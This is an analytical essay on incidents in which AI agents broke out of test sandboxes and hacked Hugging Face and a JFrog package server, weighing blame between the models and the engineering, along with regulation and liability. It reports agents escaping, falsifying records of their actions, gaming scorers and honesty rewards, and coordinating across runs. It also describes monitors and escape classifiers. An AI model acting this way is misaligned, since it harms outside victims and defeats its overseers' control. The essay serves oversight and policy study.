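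The explanation least damaging to OpenAI combines a highly capable model, unusual test conditions and a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI includes all three in its technical report, where it stresses that the test settings were "not reflective" of its products. In one heading, it also states that it ran such evaluations "in a secure environment". The first three points are well supported, but the environment was not secure, although OpenAI intended it to be.

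OpenAI, much like Amazon, worded one reassurance narrowly. On 28 July it wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in that attack, but it was already on sale. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that agents had regained administrator rights on its package server on 19 July. Those agents ran on a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, though with different later training. Both statements can be true because the first covers only Hugging Face.

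Anthropic's revised account moved blame from the test environment towards its own models, which seems to go against the interest of a company known for alignment, though some critics would disagree. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser, accused Anthropic of promoting regulation to hold back competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported in August that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly defended the company's approach to regulation and to talking about risk.

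If Sacks is right, alarming findings about Claude help Anthropic. But reassuring findings also help it, by protecting sales. Since a financial motive could explain any statement Anthropic might make, it gives no reason to discount one statement more than another. Sacks's own investments raise the same difficulty in judging his statements.

### Vendors, victims and everyone else

| Party | Effect of a model explanation | Effect of an engineering explanation |
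|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Advertises skill but alarms regulators | Promises a repair but admits negligence |
| Security vendors | Creates a new threat to sell against | Creates demand for existing controls |
| Safety organisations | Shows that their research is needed | Suggests spending on ordinary security instead |
| Sceptics of AI risk | Counts against their forecasts | Supports their forecasts |
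| Makers of breached software | Makes the flaw look hard to find | Draws attention to the flaw |
| Outside testers | Points to whoever trained the model | Points to the test they built |
| Victims | Makes the breach look hard to prevent | Strengthens a complaint against the developer but exposes their own gaps |

Security vendors are the only group that loses little under either explanation. A vendor does best if a threat is new enough to justify a new budget and familiar enough for its product to stop. Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, written for the threat-detection company Vectra AI, called the attack "a chain of familiar primitives" and the response "the real story". In Alspach (2026), *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, an executive at the security reseller Optiv described such behaviour as "a repeatable risk pattern". Another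 company in the article has built a service that finds and logs customers' agents. The article also includes the caveat that the incidents may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test advanced hacking models. This caveat deserves more weight because it does not help vendors sell their products.

JFrog, whose package server OpenAI's agents broke into, had an obvious reason to emphasise the attacker's skill. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines" (a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) and says the chain of events took 3 million GPU hours. It notes that OpenAI ran the server itself, which makes patching slower than in JFrog's own cloud service, and that agents had exploited a credential "left behind". This account attributes the break-in to an exceptional model and the customer's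 mistakes, and does not discuss how the flaws got into JFrog's product.

JFrog's most questionable claim is that OpenAI's move to "a fully patched system" in less than two days is the new standard. Fast patching fixes only the flaws somebody has reported, and the agents soon escaped through the patched server by using an unreported flaw.

Hugging Face could look less careless by stressing that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack. It also hosts open-weight models, and its disclosure included a reason to use them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the work, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. This account suits the company's business, but it is specific enough for other defenders to test whether commercial models refuse similar requests. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against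 safety filters.

Hugging Face published its disclosure before it knew the attacker was OpenAI, so the description cannot have been influenced by a wish to bargain with OpenAI. Its later statements need more caution. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. The records could have confirmed or contradicted Hugging Face's account, so the company would be unlikely to ask for them if its account were false.

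Safety organisations have conflicting interests. Alarming findings justify their work, but METR also depends on companies for access, and OpenAI could redact its investigators' text, so one cannot assume that such a group will exaggerate. AISI is both a safety organisation and a tester, and blaming the model for its July incident would have served it in both roles, but it accepted that its own test design was partly at fault. Irregular, which built the tests in which Claude attacked real companies, has the same reason as any tester to blame the model.

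Sceptics of AI risk often have no product to sell, but they have past predictions to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they had underestimated the pace of progress in cybersecurity is therefore more informative than another sceptic's insistence that nothing had changed. Sceptics who attribute an incident to engineering failure are not necessarily siding with the companies. Hutchins, for example, called OpenAI "completely reckless".

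### How far to discount an interested witness

A motive to say something does not make it false. Amazon would have wanted to blame user error if Kiro had been entirely at fault, and also if Kiro had done nothing unusual. What the motive changes is how much a listener learns, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

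Suppose a company would blame user error 95% of the time when that was the main cause and 80% of the time when it was not. (These figures are invented.) After hearing the company blame user error, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should put user error at 54%, and someone who was already 90% sure on other evidence should be 91% sure. The company's explanation adds almost nothing, but it would count against the company only if companies blamed users more often when user error was not the main cause.

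An admission can have a much larger effect. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. If a company would admit this 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was not, the admission would raise the probability that it was true from 50% to 97%. American courts reason similarly when they accept some second-hand statements because the speaker would have made them only if they were true.

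An admission is more credible only if it goes against the interests of the party making it, though. A general apology for weak controls may improve a company's reputation, as the research on annual reports suggests. The 27 June disclosure is stronger evidence because it names a date and a decision that lawyers and regulators can pursue. Hugging Face's disclosure of two faults in its own handling of datasets is similarly specific. METR's statement that it knew of no egregious power-seeking outside artificial scenarios also goes against its interests, since a group that warns about such behaviour would gain attention by finding some.

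The timing of an admission matters more for judging the speaker than for establishing what happened. OpenAI confirmed after a press report that its agents had used a German wiki. It deserves little credit for candour, but its confirmation is still good evidence that the agents used the wiki.

Judging each claim in a statement separately also helps. Amazon's customers could have contradicted its claim that only Cost Explorer had failed, so inventing that claim would have been risky. Nobody outside the company could check the phrase "not AI", though most of the argument depended on it. Actions that cost money are harder to fake than either claim. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model and of models derived from it. A company that privately blamed only a package server could have replaced the server and kept the model.

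## How the explanation shapes company measures, regulation and liability

A company that blames its model for an incident might withdraw the model, change its training or build the next one more slowly. If it blames its sandbox instead, it would probably spend on isolation and on checking whoever builds its tests, and it would have little reason to change how it trains. A company's response is therefore some evidence of which explanation it believes, though companies also act to satisfy the public. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took measures that fit both explanations, even when their statements favoured one.

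### OpenAI's four-part plan

OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

The security part of OpenAI's plan is designed on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. OpenAI is closing direct and indirect routes to the internet for high-risk agents, except for a cached service that some jobs need, and putting two independent layers of network controls around the agents. It is also using its own models to search the research environment for flaws. These are engineering remedies, but a company needs this many layers only if it believes its agents can find flaws that nobody else has found. The plan therefore implies that OpenAI also partly accepts the explanation based on model capability.

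The monitoring part changes what on-call staff do when they are unsure about a severe alert from a chain-of-thought monitor. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert and took over a host machine about 75 minutes after that, so a pause within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have prevented both. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when responders correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test, because people in their position might still dismiss such an alert as false.

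Only the alignment part is meant to change the model itself. OpenAI will penalise misaligned behaviour across more kinds of training task and train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. It will also test models it never intends to release, like the one that led the attack. The plan includes thresholds for intervening in a training run, but OpenAI has published no values for them, so outsiders can't tell how much misbehaviour would trigger an intervention.

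The incident response part specifies who may stop an evaluation and which warning signs staff must report to their leaders. One such sign is unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. Responders saw this on 27 June, but their leaders missed its significance. A better sandbox or a better-behaved model might have prevented the attack, but neither would have fixed that communication failure.

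According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with the largest planned run still on hold in late August. The pause looks like a response to the model's capability, but OpenAI also had an engineering reason to stop, because training runs had used the same kind of package server as the tests.

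### Anthropic's pauses and its rules for testers

On 30 July Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and its operations, and stopping its cybersecurity evaluations fitted that diagnosis. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, which fitted less well because all three incidents it had disclosed came from an outside firm's tests. During the pause it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape these environments. It had to adapt the classifier so that training would not reward models for evading it.

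Some of Anthropic's most expensive measures came before the incidents, so they are not evidence of how it interpreted the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, after the model began writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and gaming a reward for honesty. It then changed the faulty tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. This shows that a developer can correct a model's propensity while losing only a few days of training if it notices the habit early. From April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

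Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules.

| Rule for testers | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | A connection that nobody knew was open |
| The model under test first tries to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
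| Testers confirm that each task is solvable in principle | Agents that get stuck and look for other routes |
| Prompts state the limits as instructions | False statements about the environment |
| A monitor that knows the limits can end the exercise | Misconduct that nobody notices until later |

The fourth rule replaces a claim such as "You do not have internet access" with an instruction such as "You should not access the internet". If somebody leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that the sites it reaches are simulated. The instruction applies either way, but it only works if the model follows it. A similar reminder to Mythos 5 soon lost much of its effect in Anthropic's reruns, so testers should probably repeat the instruction during long runs.

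A tester can prove that a task is solvable by solving it first, but if the task is beyond current models, a human expert may need days to do so. An agent can still fail at a solvable task, and the August rules did not require a permitted way for it to give up, although having one reliably stopped the internal research model in Anthropic's later reruns.

### Slowing the whole field

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had signed it. The statement asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow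 AI Down*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not ask for a pause.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. The sponsors, state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, linked this request to agents that had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked companies. The statement's main concern is that AI companies may soon automate their own research, so it was not simply a response to the attack on Hugging Face. It did not mention the open connections or the missed alerts. Its remedy follows from attributing the incidents to model capability, since companies can check a network setting without slowing development.

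Engineering concerns also support slowing down. Altman's stated reason was to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, which is mostly security work. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring had also been told that tests must keep pace with the release schedule, an excuse that would have been weaker under a slower schedule.

The main objection to slowing down is that a company that does so alone may fall behind. The Next Web quotes a Google DeepMind employee who signed the statement but doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that defenders will need better models to fend off attacks using open-weight ones, which are only months behind. The case for slowing down therefore depends largely on whether defenders benefit more from better models or from more time.

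The clearest slowdown was at Anthropic, which had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that no incident had prompted it, so it is poor evidence of how Anthropic explains the summer's events. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

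### What California requires developers to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury.
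- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth kind also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and that it show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

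Only the fourth kind can cover an incident in which nobody is hurt and no catastrophe occurs, and it requires that the incident be attributed to the model. Leaving a network connection open or ignoring an alert does not qualify, however careless. Someone therefore has to judge that the model was deceptive before the duty to report arises, although the report is meant to help officials understand what happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the law for this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and note that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

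At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking.

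Arnold and Llerena also wrote in July that nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The investigators later found that some had falsified records of their actions, and that many aimed to trick OpenAI's scorer. These findings make the case for deception stronger than when the official spoke. The risk condition remains the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and its link to any future catastrophe is indirect.

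A report would also have revealed little. The law requires it to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report does not have to state the cause, and it is exempt from the state's public records law.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal would improve on the present law because it does not depend on deception. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably at least some of Claude's break-ins, but apparently not the takeover of OpenAI's own package server in June. That takeover harmed no third party, but a report on it might have led someone to question the restart.

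The emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A lower reporting threshold could overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena would allow brief or periodic reports for most events and let officials demand more. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California had to secure.

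### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The words "directly or indirectly" allow a model to count as a cause alongside a faulty sandbox. The Act therefore does not require anyone to decide between model capability and engineering failure before classifying an event as a serious incident.

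The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, goes further by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to their models within five days of learning of the model's involvement. They must also provide a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. This analysis covers both explanations, model capability and engineering failure.

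The Act is weaker on incidents before release. It generally exempts research, testing and development of a model not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's research model was never on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was. Lawyers could argue about whether a test that reaches the real internet by accident is a test in real-world conditions.

| Incident | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU rules? |
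|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The state said no, though later evidence of deception reopens the question | Arguably, because one model was on the market and agents breached a real company |
| Claude at Irregular | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment | Possibly, if personal data or serious damage brings a case within the definition |
| AISI and the GitHub maintainer | Probably not, because the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer | Probably not, because AISI found no resulting harm |

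These are interpretations of the definitions, not rulings. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the first two sets of incidents.

### Negligence, defective products and intent

In a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. An engineering explanation identifies the careless act, such as restarting the tests without removing the route to the internet. A company does not escape liability by proving that the model's capability also contributed, because a leak and a strong model can both be but-for causes of the harm.

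The model's strength can even make the carelessness worse. Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of harm that it prevents, multiplied by the size *L* of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*

In the first invented example, sealing the sandbox lowers the risk by 4 percentage points with a weak model and by 58 with a strong one. If the harm would cost $10 million, the laboratory should be willing to spend up to $400,000 on the seal with the weak model and up to $5.8 million with the strong one. A court could therefore expect a higher standard of care from a developer that advertises its model's skill.

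Attributing an incident to the model works as a defence only if the model's behaviour was unforeseeable. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that agents' attempts to get online were unforeseeable, because its staff had seen such attempts in May. An outside tester might have a better case, since it did not train the model and may know little about how it behaves. Even a strong claim could fail if the loss was purely financial, because many American courts restrict negligence claims for such losses.

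Product liability law is a better fit when an incident is attributed to the model. Victims generally don't have to prove carelessness if a product was defective, but in many American states those claiming a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative was available. Anthropic's comparison of two training branches is the kind of evidence that could help show this, because the branch with more alignment tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released Mythos 5. But the law mostly applies to products sold or supplied commercially, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack. The EU's new product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it.

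Computer-crime law depends on a person's state of mind. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion would likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. That deliberate intent is missing in OpenAI's case. The Act's main provisions apply to someone who knowingly or intentionally gains access without authorisation. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to find that intent in a human.

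OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test software, and no public evidence shows that anyone there knew of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The agents admitted in writing that they were out of scope, which is strong evidence of propensity but does not prove any employee's intent. The case would be different if staff had known that agents were breaking into outside systems and let them continue.

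California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also reports that the suit blames the attack on a lack of safeguards. The suit thus treats the attack as an engineering failure and attributes the knowledge to the company rather than to the agents. OpenAI has said that it deliberately switched off some safeguards, so it is likely to argue that the remaining ones were reasonable.

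### Who should investigate

Lawsuits and subpoenas can force a company to hand over records, but they also give it reasons to say as little as possible. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff, who work under the board's direction. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model.

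Such a board could examine both the agents and the people who ran them, whereas METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. It could also obtain training records and compare incidents at several organizations, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and AISI's tests.

There are serious objections to investigating AI incidents the way air accidents are investigated. Air accident investigators rely on flight recorders and common technical standards, and AI developers have no equivalent. Many people with the right expertise work for the companies or depend on them for access. A public report could reveal unpatched flaws or trade secrets. An official finding of "probable cause" might also encourage people to look for a single cause, though the NTSB does list contributing factors.

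The closest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022, partly on the NTSB's example. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a major intrusion into its email service. It had no power to demand records, and it included people from the technology industry, which raised doubts about its independence. It lasted until January 2025, when the government dismissed its members.

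Others would rather prevent incidents through regular checks. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Ro Khanna does not regret opposing the bill and wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he calls "the exact issue that caused" the incident. Regulating training might have removed the rewards for going out of bounds, but a regulator with only that task would have had no reason to inspect the package server.

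So far the calls have led mainly to enforcement. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, according to Mission Local. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, before it sued. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, and a new self-regulatory framework from President Trump. None of these is a standing body for explaining AI incidents.

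### Choosing measures before the cause is settled

Companies usually have to act before anyone knows how much the model and the sandbox each contributed to an incident. In the invented cases used earlier, sealing the sandbox leaves a 57% chance of harm if nearly all of the risk came from the model, and replacing the model leaves a 55% chance if nearly all of it came from the sandbox. A laboratory that thinks these two cases are equally likely faces a risk of about 30% if it makes either repair alone, but only 1% if it makes both.

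Some measures help under either explanation and cost fairly little, so a company can start with those. Whether to take more expensive measures, such as withdrawing a model or slowing development, depends more on which explanation is correct.

| Measure | Worth taking under | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test networks, with a check before each run | Either | Less realistic tests, and the model keeps its habits |
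| Monitors that can stop a run | Either | False alarms and lost test results |
| Clear limits and a permitted way to give up | Either | Very little, unless testers rely on them alone |
| Repair of exploitable or impossible training tasks | Either | Weeks of delay |
| Reports on near misses, including internal ones | Either | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Patching only the flaw that agents used | Engineering explanation | Agents find another way out, as they did in July |
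| Audits of outside testers only | Engineering explanation | The same model misbehaves in a customer's system |
| Retraining or withdrawing one model | Model explanation | The company loses a useful model, and the next one finds the same hole |
| Slower development of stronger models | Mainly the model explanation | Benefits arrive later, rivals may catch up, and today's holes stay open |
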